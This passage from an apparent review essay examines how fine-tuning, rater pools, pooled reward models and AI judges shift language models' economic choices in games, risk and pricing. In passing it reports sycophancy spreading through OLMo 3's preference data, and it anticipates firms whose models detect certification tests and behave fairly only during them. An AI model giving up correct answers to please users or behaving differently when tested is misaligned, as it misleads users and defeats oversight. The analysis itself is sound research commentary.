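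GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for people, despite being prompted to maximise its points. Its cooperation rate stayed between 94 and 100 percent across the six dilemmas, while people's ranged from 18 to 43 percent. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model cooperates too much and hardly responds to payoffs.

Part of this could come from the answer format. The prompts always used 1 for the cooperative action, and the first sample answer in the dilemma began "1 | 1 | 0", which means cooperating first, returning cooperation and punishing defection. GPT-4o usually played this way. With the instructions written for human participants, it cooperated with defectors 95 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. But it accepted the worst ultimatum offer only 54 percent of the time, so it wasn't copying blindly.

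To write the training examples, the researchers needed a formula for each kind of player. Let E(x, y) be a player's average payoff from using strategy x against someone who uses strategy y, with an equal chance of moving first or second. The self-interested player chooses x to maximise

E(x, y)

and the moral player chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ) · E(x, y) + κ · E(x, x)

The second term, E(x, x), is the payoff if the other player used the same strategy. It represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow, and κ is its weight, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.5. For y they used average human behaviour, in which 33 percent cooperate when moving first, 28 percent return cooperation and 11 percent cooperate after a defection.

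Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 45 and mutual defection pays each 15, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. On average, the first mover earns 0.28 × 45 + 0.72 × 10 = 19.8 by cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 15 = 23.25 by defecting. The self-interested player therefore defects as first mover, and also defects as second mover.

The moral player's best strategy, by a tiny margin, is to defect when moving first and to do the opposite of the other player when moving second. If both players follow it, the first mover gets 90 and the second gets 10. The average of 50 is higher than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The moral formula counts only the player's own payoff, so the strategy that scores best can be one that few people would call moral.

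Each version learned from 400 dilemmas with different payoffs. The target answers showed the calculation and then the best strategy. In at least 320 of the dilemmas, that strategy differed from what an altruistic or inequality-averse player would choose.

### Results in the three games

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each player took the action. Two columns are for the original GPT-4o with a few added sentences of instructions, either to be purely self-interested or to balance its own points against moral concerns.

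| Action | People | Original GPT-4o | Told to be self-interested | Told to be moral | Trained to be self-interested | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 66 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invests | 44 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
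| Trust: returns money | 33 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal offer | 91 | 92 | 95 | 52 | 56 | 49 |

The training succeeded most clearly in teaching the model to return cooperation, which the moral version did 89 percent of the time and the self-interested version never did. Both versions used the same starting model and technique, so the difference must come from the data.

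Other results don't fit the formulas. A self-interested receiver in the trust game should never return money, but the self-interested version returned money 55 percent of the time. In the ultimatum game, accepting every offer is the best choice under both formulas, but training lowered acceptance from 92 percent to 56 percent in the self-interested version and 49 percent in the moral one.

The self-interested version also cooperated every time it moved first, although defecting would have earned more in all six dilemmas if others had behaved as it predicted. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice. The tests' 20-character answer limit may also have contributed, because the training examples taught the model to calculate before answering.

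The researchers also fitted a utility function to each version's choices. The estimated κ rose from 0.05 in the original model to 0.41 in the moral version, close to the target of 0.5. In the self-interested version it rose to 0.17, although the target was zero. The weight on being ahead of the other player, b, fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the self-interested version and 0.44 in the moral one, compared with a target of zero for both.

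### Self-driving cars and prices

One applied test used a scenario in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100 when the scenario had it riding with a family member, and at 87.5 when riding with a coworker. The moral version's ratings were 66 and 67, respectively.

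Lu and colleagues attribute the first pair of ratings to self-interest under changing stakes. But the buyer is a passenger in both scenarios, so a self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers in both. Yet the self-interested version rated that car at 0 and 1. The two versions differ, but not as their formulas predict.

In the other test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The equilibrium price was 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The researchers ran each pairing three times under each of two prompts and averaged the last 20 rounds.

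| Prompt emphasises | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Undercutting rivals | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Both trained versions charged less than the original. Lu and colleagues consider the moral version's below-equilibrium price of 1.44 consistent with its moral preferences, but the formula implies a price above the equilibrium. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so a positive κ pushes prices up. With κ at 0.5, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71. The moral version may be a less collusive seller, but its training formula doesn't explain why.

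### Teaching risk attitudes through statements

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used DPO to train the attitudes to risk of Llama 3 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They used a language model's descriptions of 400 invented people, such as a software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market. The models being studied classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.

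The "human" risk preferences in the title are labels assigned by language models, not measurements of people. Llama labeled 94.5 percent of the women risk-averse but only 24.5 percent of the men, and for OLMo the figures were 90 and 16 percent. Women do take somewhat less risk than men on average in investment tasks, but these labels turn an average difference into something close to a rule about individuals.

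The researchers then paired each person with a statement that matched the label and one that didn't. For a risk-loving person, the better answer might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the worse one might express a preference for lower risk. None of the training pairs involved choosing between gambles.

The test used new invented people. The model compared a gamble with seven sure amounts, and the researchers used its choices to estimate a value function like the one used earlier for loss aversion. The function has an exponent α for gains and a weight λ on losses. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55 in Llama and from 1.03 to 1.09 in OLMo. For people described as risk-seeking about both, λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16 in Llama and from 1.03 to 0.98 in OLMo.

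Every estimate moved in the intended direction, but α never changed by more than 0.009. Taken literally, Llama's new estimates for the cautious group imply risking $100 on a coin flip for a chance to win $44, compared with $36 before training, and neither bet is cautious. The direction of the change is more credible than its size. The dollar amounts are probably not meaningful, because the published method compares a sure sum in dollars with the formula's output, which is a utility.

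The new descriptions also stated people's attitudes openly, and one called a woman financially "a risk taker". The training therefore seems to have made the models slightly better at following a description, and it didn't give them one fixed attitude to risk.

### Documents about selfish and generous users

*Social Priors* trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a chat model, to predict synthetic news articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. None of this text explained how to play a game. The documents were divided into sets that covered the same tasks but attributed different motives to users, such as helping others in the prosocial set and exploiting others in the antisocial set.

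In a trust game where they could send up to $10, the prosocial copies sent more to strangers than the antisocial copies did, but both sent more than the original model. In a further experiment, copies trained on 1 percent antisocial documents and 99 percent ordinary web text sent $4.38, compared with $3.51 for those trained only on antisocial documents. Further training on ordinary text may therefore raise transfers by itself, and the antisocial content may then lower them from that higher level.

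OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct followed the simpler pattern. It sent $2.30 before training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training.

The antisocial documents seem to have taught Qwen to distrust people more than to care less about other people's payoffs. The antisocial copies sent 8 cents to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, they sent $7.19, more than the $5.40 that the prosocial copies sent. The other player still received whatever the device didn't return, so a selfish sender would have kept the money. In OLMo, the antisocial copies also sent more to the device than to a person, but less than the prosocial copies did.

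In a dictator game, the prosocial copies gave more on average to users of AI assistants, but how much the antisocial copies gave varied considerably between training runs. The evidence that the documents changed generosity is therefore weaker than the evidence that they changed trust.

Prosocial training didn't reliably improve cooperation either. In a simulation where five copies of a model share a lake and overfishing destroys the stock, the original model kept the fish stock from collapsing for 12 months in all 5 runs. Groups of prosocial copies did so in 6 of 15 runs, and groups of antisocial copies in none. Document training also made the models worse at following answer formats. Every model, including the original, got extra training to repair this, but some of the failures may still come from poor execution of the task.

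### Data, transfer, wording and side effects

| | Lu and colleagues | Liu, Yang and Tam | *Social Priors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 400 worked dilemmas per version | Paired statements for 400 invented people | 12,358 documents, about 11 million words, per version |
| New tasks | Mixed results in other games, cars and pricing | Small shifts in choices between gambles and sure amounts | Changes in trust, fishing and responses to users |
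| Rewording | Large changes in some games | No test of reworded gambles | Beliefs about users held across question formats, but transfers depended on who the partner was |
| Side effects | Better resistance to jailbreaks, similar factual accuracy | No change in general knowledge | Suspicion of users, lower scores on some benchmarks |

Small datasets were enough to change choices that resembled the training examples. The fine-tuning by Wang and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster, described earlier, also worked best on new choices of the same kind. *Social Priors* used far more text and affected a wider range of choices, but the effects were harder to predict.

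In Lu and colleagues' results, removing identity cues, phrases telling the model what kind of agent it is, changed the models' choices considerably, although they write that it made little difference. Without the cues, the self-interested version returned money in the trust game 9 percent of the time instead of 55 percent, and the moral version accepted 86 percent of ultimatum offers instead of 49 percent. In the dilemma worked through above, the moral version cooperated first 90 percent of the time with the cues, but without them it always gave the formula's odd answer, defecting first and cooperating only with defectors.

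The side effects were sometimes large. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the model's score rose from 0.22 to 0.84 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The fine-tuned model also answered harmless requests slightly more often, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. But Lu and colleagues don't say which version they tested, and without a control trained on something like arithmetic in the same format, the improvement can't be attributed to either utility function.

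The antisocial copies in *Social Priors* attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. They were also more likely than the original model to help with malicious requests. A developer who used this training only to make a model warier in negotiations would therefore also make it a worse assistant.

### What deliberate training can explain

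These experiments show that developers can choose the direction of a shift, since neither supervised training nor DPO inherently makes models more generous or cautious. The same supervised method produced one version of GPT-4o that returned cooperation and another that refused to, and the same DPO procedure both raised and lowered risk estimates.

Changes that both versions share need another explanation. Both versions of GPT-4o accepted fewer ultimatum offers, and both versions of Qwen sent more to strangers. These changes might come from the answer format, from features common to both datasets or from further training of any kind. Researchers who train only one version can easily mistake them for the effect of the chosen preference. The same risk applies to the helpful, harmless and honest fine-tuning by Ouyang and colleagues, which had no opposite version.

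None of the three studies explains why ordinary chat training shifts economic preferences the way it does. They all start from chat models and use data chosen to push preferences in one direction. Ordinary preference data mix judgments about accuracy, tone, safety and length, and mostly concern subjects other than economics. *Social Priors* makes it more plausible that such data could affect choices about money, but doesn't identify which part would do so. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a base model on a real preference dataset and another copy on the same dataset without, for example, answers that warn about risk. If only the first became cautious, the warnings would be a likely cause.

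### Setting preferences by training or by prompt

Lu and colleagues argue for training over prompting because a prompt that works in one game may fail in another. When they told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated every time the other player had, even though this lowered its own payoff, while the trained version never cooperated in return. Training also suits an agent that runs for a long time without supervision, because the trained preference doesn't depend on an instruction that later text might contradict.

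The comparison gives the trained model an advantage, however. It was trained on 400 worked solutions, while the prompted model was given a few sentences and limited to 20 characters for its answer. The researchers rule out detailed prompts because they would hard-code the decision rules, but a user who wants a reliable agent has no reason to object to that.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, came closer to self-interested play without any fine-tuning than the version of GPT-4o trained for it. Under the standard prompt, which told players to maximise their points, they cooperated in at most 2 percent of the dilemma decisions on average and accepted every ultimatum offer. A short instruction may be enough to produce self-interested play if the model can work out what follows from it.

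Prompts are also cheaper than training, and anyone can read and change them. They can shift attitudes to risk more than training does. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, instructions moved the Llama chat model's questionnaire score much further than training towards opposite targets did. Training can even make later instructions ineffective, as when the fine-tuned Mistral bet nothing after being told to be risk-loving.

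A prompt therefore seems the better choice for preferences that differ between users, such as how much risk to take with savings. Training makes more sense for a fixed objective that prompts fail to produce, provided the developer tests the trained model in the setting where it will be used. A developer can also combine the two. The moral version's training prompt always gave κ as 0.5. Training on many values of κ might teach the model to apply whatever weight a user states in the prompt.

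## Whose preferences the training brings in

Lu and colleagues chose the preferences they trained into GPT-4o and wrote them down as formulas. Ordinary chat training has no such formula, so if it makes a model more cautious or generous, the change could come from raters' own tastes about money, the kind of advice raters approve of, the developer's decisions, or the role of assistant itself. These explanations lead to different predictions, which fairly simple experiments could test. Most of the evidence so far concerns opinions, harm and flattery rather than money.

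### Four explanations and how to test them

Raters might favour answers that match their own tastes. Someone who would never stake 6 of their last 10 dollars may mark down an answer that recommends it. If raters' tastes are the main source of the preferences a model picks up in this training, a model trained by cautious raters should be more cautious than one trained by bold raters. To test this, researchers could have a large group of raters play paid games and use their choices to sort them into cautious and bold groups. Both groups would then judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, and each group's judgements would train a separate copy of the same model.

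Raters might instead reward advice that sounds responsible, whatever they would do themselves. A rater who stakes 6 of 10 dollars can still prefer an answer that recommends staking 2 and warns about losses. In that case, the cautious and the bold raters would train nearly identical models, both more cautious than the bold raters are. Another test needs only one group of raters. For a random half of the pairs, they would say which answer is better, and for the other half, which choice they would make with their own money. If models trained on the two sets of judgements differ, the raters approve of different choices from the ones they would make themselves.

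Developers decide who rates the answers, what instructions the raters follow, which requests go into the data and, increasingly, which AI model does the judging. If these decisions matter most, adding one line to the instructions, such as "prefer answers that mention possible losses", should change the model even when the raters stay the same. The 2026 study of cooperation described earlier fits this explanation, since a model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning capability. But companies probably also hire different raters, so only an experiment that keeps the raters fixed can separate their influence from that of the developer's other decisions.

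The assistant role could make a model generous even if training never rewarded generosity. An assistant is a character with no use for money, so it has little reason to keep any. Researchers could test this by asking the model to choose on behalf of a named person, such as Maria, who needs the money for rent on Friday. If the role causes the generosity, the model should keep much more for Maria than it keeps for itself.

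Some existing results suggest this. Llama 3.3 70B and three of the models that Cook and colleagues tested favoured keeping far more money as advisers than as players, but OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral 7B favoured gifts of around half in both roles. The role could explain why some models offer more than half, but not why so many gifts are close to half, because a character that cares about the recipient and has no use for money should give everything away. It doesn't explain caution either, since such a character has no reason to mind losing money.

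### The people behind the ratings

The training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant made from GPT-3, closely mixed raters' judgements with the developer's decisions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of whether they were sensitive to different groups' preferences and could spot harmful answers. For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers.

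OpenAI asked the contractors to work out what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, helpfulness came first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. The contractors were therefore judging how well an answer served someone else. A contractor comparing two answers about a bet, for example, would have been judging the advice rather than reporting their own taste for risk, though their tastes could still have influenced the judgement.

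Two contractors agreed on which answer was better 73 percent of the time. If every comparison split contractors in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16, because two people would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A separate group of contractors who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, so the screening probably didn't create the agreement. These figures come from everyday requests, nearly half of them for the model to write something. Raters could disagree much more about how much risk to take with savings.

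For opinions, researchers can at least measure which people a model resembles. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from US opinion surveys. They compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread in each of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the two sets of answers move apart along the response scale. If a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" therefore lowers the score less than one that answers "not at all". The table gives the scores for an earlier model from each company and a later one trained on human feedback.

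| Group | AI21 j1-grande | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | OpenAI davinci | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. But OpenAI's tuned model matched every one of these groups, including liberals, less well than davinci did. It ended up closest to liberals because it moved away from them least. The match worsened partly because the tuned model's answers had become less varied. For example, when asked whether Joe Biden was doing a good job, it gave approval a probability of more than 99 percent, which is more unanimous than any large group of people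 is likely to be. The models compared are also not strict base–chat pairs, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning.

Later work supports the narrowing more clearly than the political direction. The survey comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues and the training experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, described earlier, point to it. The training experiment also shows that the people behind the data can set the direction of a shift. The 2023 comparison can't show that they did so at OpenAI or AI21, because it compares the models with the American public, not with the raters who trained them.

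A model whose opinions are closer to wealthy people's also does not necessarily share their attitudes to money. If it did, it would probably take more risk, since wealthy people can absorb losses more easily, but Ouyang and colleagues report a shift toward taking less risk.

### Changing the rater pool

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which lets researchers test whether it matters who the raters are. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), come from 75 countries. The dataset includes samples that match the UK and US populations on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100.

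Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used these data to change whose ratings count. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, and drew 145 people from the 1,394 with usable ratings. They then trained copies of base Llama models with DPO on four versions of the data:

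- every rater's comparisons (57,750 pairs);
- the same comparisons, with each rater weighted by their chance of being on a panel;
- the comparisons of the 145 people on the panel (5,737 pairs);
- the comparisons of the raters in PRISM's own US sample (9,541 pairs from 230 people).

GPT-5.2 judged the models against 75 rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. It wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the panel's model beat the one trained on every rater in 62 percent of comparisons, and beat the US sample's model in 58 percent. The reweighted model beat the one trained on every rater in only 52 percent.

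Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce models that better reflect the public's values, but their proof makes it hard to accept representativeness as the explanation for the panel's lead. The proof shows that reweighting every rater gives the same training objective as the panel method does on average across all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause, the reweighted model should have done about as well as the panel's. The reweighted model's advantage was 2 percentage points, and even that could have another cause, because reweighting also stops people who rated more answers from counting for more.

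The extra 10 points must have another cause. The panel's model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the model trained on every rater. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model for fewer steps and the ranking stayed the same, so larger changes to the parameters don't explain the lead. The 145 people chosen may, by chance, have been especially good raters to train on. The main experiments used a single panel and no randomly chosen group of the same size, which would be the obvious control. Despite the quotas, only 56 of the 145 were in the US.

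Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters also changes the conversations and their topics. A test that isolates the raters' influence would have everyone judge the same answers to the same prompts.

Even so, these models are well suited to a first test of economic preferences because they all start from the same base model. Researchers could give each of them the dictator game and the six-gamble menu. If the models barely differed, raters' demographics would be a poor guide to the preferences they bring in. If they differed a lot, a follow-up with shared prompts would be worth running.

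None of the studies discussed here compares raters' own economic choices with those of the model they trained. Demographic data can't replace that comparison, since people of the same age, sex and education can differ greatly in how much risk they take or how much they give. The PRISM survey asked people about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. A survey like this could also ask each rater to make a real gamble and a real gift, which would take a few minutes.

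### Ratings that may not be preferences

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to pass on, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect any. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by one person, 20 percent had scores at least 15 points apart.

Some of this instability could affect models' economic preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher score. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in 1971. A rater could therefore choose a safe bet over a risky one but score the risky one higher on a slider, and a model trained on choices could learn the opposite attitude to risk from a model trained on scores.

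The paper also reports results for PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were just random noise, it would not shift the average in one direction.

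Strict raters may, however, look consistent simply because their scores are near the top of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every request above 90 can't produce a gap of 15 points. Removing inconsistent raters would then partly mean removing lenient ones. A developer who did this to clean the data would also give strict people's judgements more weight, perhaps without noticing.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and their evidence doesn't cover questions about money. They also accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better. People are less likely to agree on which advice about a gamble is better, so raters may be most likely to make up a preference on the spot when judging it.

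### How pooling weighs people

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has chosen how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, even if every rating is sincere. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that the result depends on who rates, which answers they compare and how the reward model fits the data, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

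Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer advice to buy bonds and 40 percent prefer advice to buy a mix of bonds and shares. The reward gap is the same as in the earlier 60–40 example, where a model with no initial leaning ended up choosing the majority's answer 84 percent of the time at a β of 0.25. The model would choose that answer 60 percent of the time at a β of 1, and 98 percent of the time at a β of 0.1, the value Sana and colleagues used. If the software always picks the most likely answer, as they had it do in their evaluation, the model never gives the minority's answer. This is close to the preference collapse described earlier, and it means that users who share the minority's view almost never get the advice they would prefer.

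Very different groups of raters can produce the same 60–40 split. Sixty percent could always choose bonds while the other 40 percent never do, or every rater could choose bonds 60 percent of the time. Or 20 percent could always choose bonds while the other 80 percent have no preference and pick at random. The reward model learns the same gap in each case. In the last case, the preference of a fifth of the raters would determine the advice nearly every user gets.

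Adding a third option can reverse the outcome. Suppose the raters also consider advice to buy only shares, with these rankings:

- 60 percent prefer bonds to the mix and the mix to shares;
- 40 percent prefer the mix to shares and shares to bonds.

A majority still prefers bonds to either alternative. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward is about 0.30 higher for the mix than for bonds, and about 1.24 lower for shares than for bonds. With β at 0.25 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model recommends the mix 77 percent of the time, bonds 23 percent and shares almost never. The mix gets the highest reward because each option has a single reward fitted to all its comparisons, and everyone prefers the mix to shares. This resembles the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

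If nobody compares the mix with shares, bonds come out ahead again, with 72 percent. The raters and their preferences are the same in both cases, and only the developer's choice of which answers to show them has changed.

Pooling can even override a preference that everyone shares. Rawat describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. It shows that the standard ways of fitting such a model can produce one that scores an answer above another that every rater prefers. For example, two answers about savings might be nearly identical, except that one is slightly clearer and has slightly fewer warnings, and every rater prefers it. If the model has learned from comparisons between other, very different answers to reward warnings strongly, it can still give the less clear answer the higher score. Large reward models learn their own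 features, which should make such mistakes rarer, but the method doesn't rule them out.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the habit of using a single score to reinforcement learning's earlier use on control problems with one clear goal, such as minimising energy use. A higher score means better behaviour in those problems, but not necessarily when the score has to represent many people who want different things. Some newer methods make explicit how they weigh people's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, which Rawat describes, uses an egalitarian rule so that a minority's preferences aren't lost in the average.

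### What developers put into the data

Developers choose which conversations go into the preference data as well as who judges them. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined the values in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 examples, then trained a classifier to label the rest. In the hand-labelled sample, 37 percent of examples were about seeking practical information, 31 percent about wisdom or knowledge, 6 percent about empathy and helpfulness, and 3 percent about justice and rights. The researchers conclude that prosocial values are underrepresented.

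Preference training adjusts a model based on the difference between the better and the worse answer. The audit found hardly any difference, so the dataset may do little to make a model less generous.

| Value, as labelled by the classifier | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

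The labels seem to describe what users asked about more than what raters rewarded. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking whichever answer raters prefer. In the cake experiment described earlier, Murthy and colleagues found that training on this dataset increased the weight a model puts on the listener's feelings. Training on a dataset can evidently make a model more considerate of others even if few of the conversations are about empathy.

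Obi and colleagues show that an audit on this scale is feasible, but an audit of economic preferences would have to compare the two answers in each pair. Researchers could count how often the chosen answer has the stronger warning about losses, or recommends the more equal split, when the two answers differ in that respect. A large imbalance would be a plausible cause of a shift towards caution or equality. Researchers could then test it by training one model on the full data and another on data without the imbalance.

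Developers can also set preferences through written guidelines. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a short list of principles, and its judgements replace human ratings of harmlessness. The resulting preferences come from the principles and the model that applies them, and no longer, as Rawat observes, from a sample of people.

How a model handles money depends on how the judge balances the written principles, as well as on the principles themselves. A rule to be helpful favours telling a user plainly how much of 10 dollars to bet, while a rule to avoid harm favours a smaller stake and a warning. Two developers could publish the same two rules and get models that recommend betting 7 dollars and 1 dollar, because their judges weigh the rules differently. To isolate the effect of the text, a developer could change one principle, keep the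 judge and the answers the same, and compare the two trained models on gambles.

### When no person compares the answers

In the preference data for OLMo 3, a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI, models have replaced human raters almost entirely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two main parts of about 125,000 pairs each. The first is the Qwen 3 pairs mentioned earlier, in which the larger model's answer always counts as better, so nobody judges the answers. In the second, GPT-4.1 picks the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 open-weight models. A further 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations.

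Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent afterwards. Only 11 conversations in the whole preference dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and none show the model wrongly giving in.

The cause seems to be the difference between the two Qwen models, the larger of which is about 22 times as sycophantic as the smaller. When the researchers trained only on the Qwen pairs, the trained model's sycophancy rate reached 35 percent. The rate fell to 0.6 percent when they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers counted as better. In 15 more training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate.

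Attitudes to money could pass to a new model in the same way, and the formulas from earlier show how strange the result could be. If one model writes every better answer and another writes every worse answer, the reward that best explains the labels is log(pC(x)/pR(x)), where pC and pR are the probabilities that the two models give to answer x. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

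π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · (pC(x)/pR(x))^(1/β)

Suppose the model behind the better answers splits money equally in 40 percent of dictator games and keeps everything in 60 percent, while the model behind the worse answers splits equally in 20 percent and keeps everything in 80 percent. The odds of an equal split are about 2.7 times as high in the first model as in the second. If the starting model does each half the time and β is 0.25, training raises that factor to the fourth power, about 51, and the new model splits equally 98 percent of the time. It is then far more generous than either of the models it learned from, which both usually keep the money, and its preference wouldn't be that of any rater or either model.

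The calculation assumes that the training pairs include dictator games and that training reaches its optimum. OLMo's training probably meets neither condition. But sycophancy spread through pairs that contain no examples of it, so economic preferences may also shift without any mention of money in the data. Blank and colleagues found that supervised training on the better answers alone produced less than half the increase, which fits the idea that models learn mainly from the contrast between better and worse answers. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so a developer who deleted every conversation about investing might not change the model's attitude to risk.

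The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged had less than half the full dataset's effect on sycophancy. GPT-4.1 is a chat model with its own post-training, so its judgements may pass on some influence from OpenAI's raters and guidelines to a model that the Allen Institute built. To test whether this influence affects economic preferences, researchers could have two different AI judges label the same answers and compare the models trained on each set of labels.

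### Judging models by how they play

A model's preferences could come from so many sources that a regulator might prefer to test what the model does. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu, who all worked on the GPT-4o experiments described in the previous section, propose that an independent examiner run such tests. The examiner would give a model economic games suited to its job, estimate its preferences and check whether they predict its choices under new payoffs and in simulated markets. For example, a model that manages other people's money would play trust games, and one that sets prices would compete against another seller.

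A certificate would cover one combination of model version, system prompt, tools and tasks, and would lapse if any of these changed. Developers that passed, documented their tests and disclosed information about their reward models would get some legal protection if the model later caused harm. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems. Chen and colleagues expect some firms to try to detect the tests and behave fairly only during them, and want the law to treat this like cheating on car emissions tests.

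The certificate should include the system prompt, given how much it changed gifts in the study by Einwiller and colleagues. But the evidence for the approach is weaker than the proposal suggests. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's choices as robust to wording, yet its response to defectors almost reversed when Lu and colleagues gave it the instructions written for people. An examiner who used only one wording could therefore certify a model that behaves very differently under another. Chen and colleagues also write that the self-interested version settles at monopoly prices, although its average price stayed below that level in the results above.

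The proposal also requires deciding whose preferences count, because the examiner needs a standard. Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead of the other player, 0.67, with a human benchmark of 0.24. Cook and colleagues cite a human benchmark of 0.4 to 0.5 for the corresponding weight. A model with a weight of 0.45 would be nearly twice as averse to being ahead as people are by the first benchmark, but typical by the second. Chen and colleagues would leave such choices to a public board, which could set different standards for different jobs. That would at least make the decision public, whereas today it is spread across rating instructions, data filters and the choice of AI judge.

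Disclosing the reward model would reveal less than it once did, because developers that use DPO never train a separate one. For a model like OLMo 3, the useful disclosures would be the preference pairs, the instructions given to the AI judge and the names of the models that wrote the answers.
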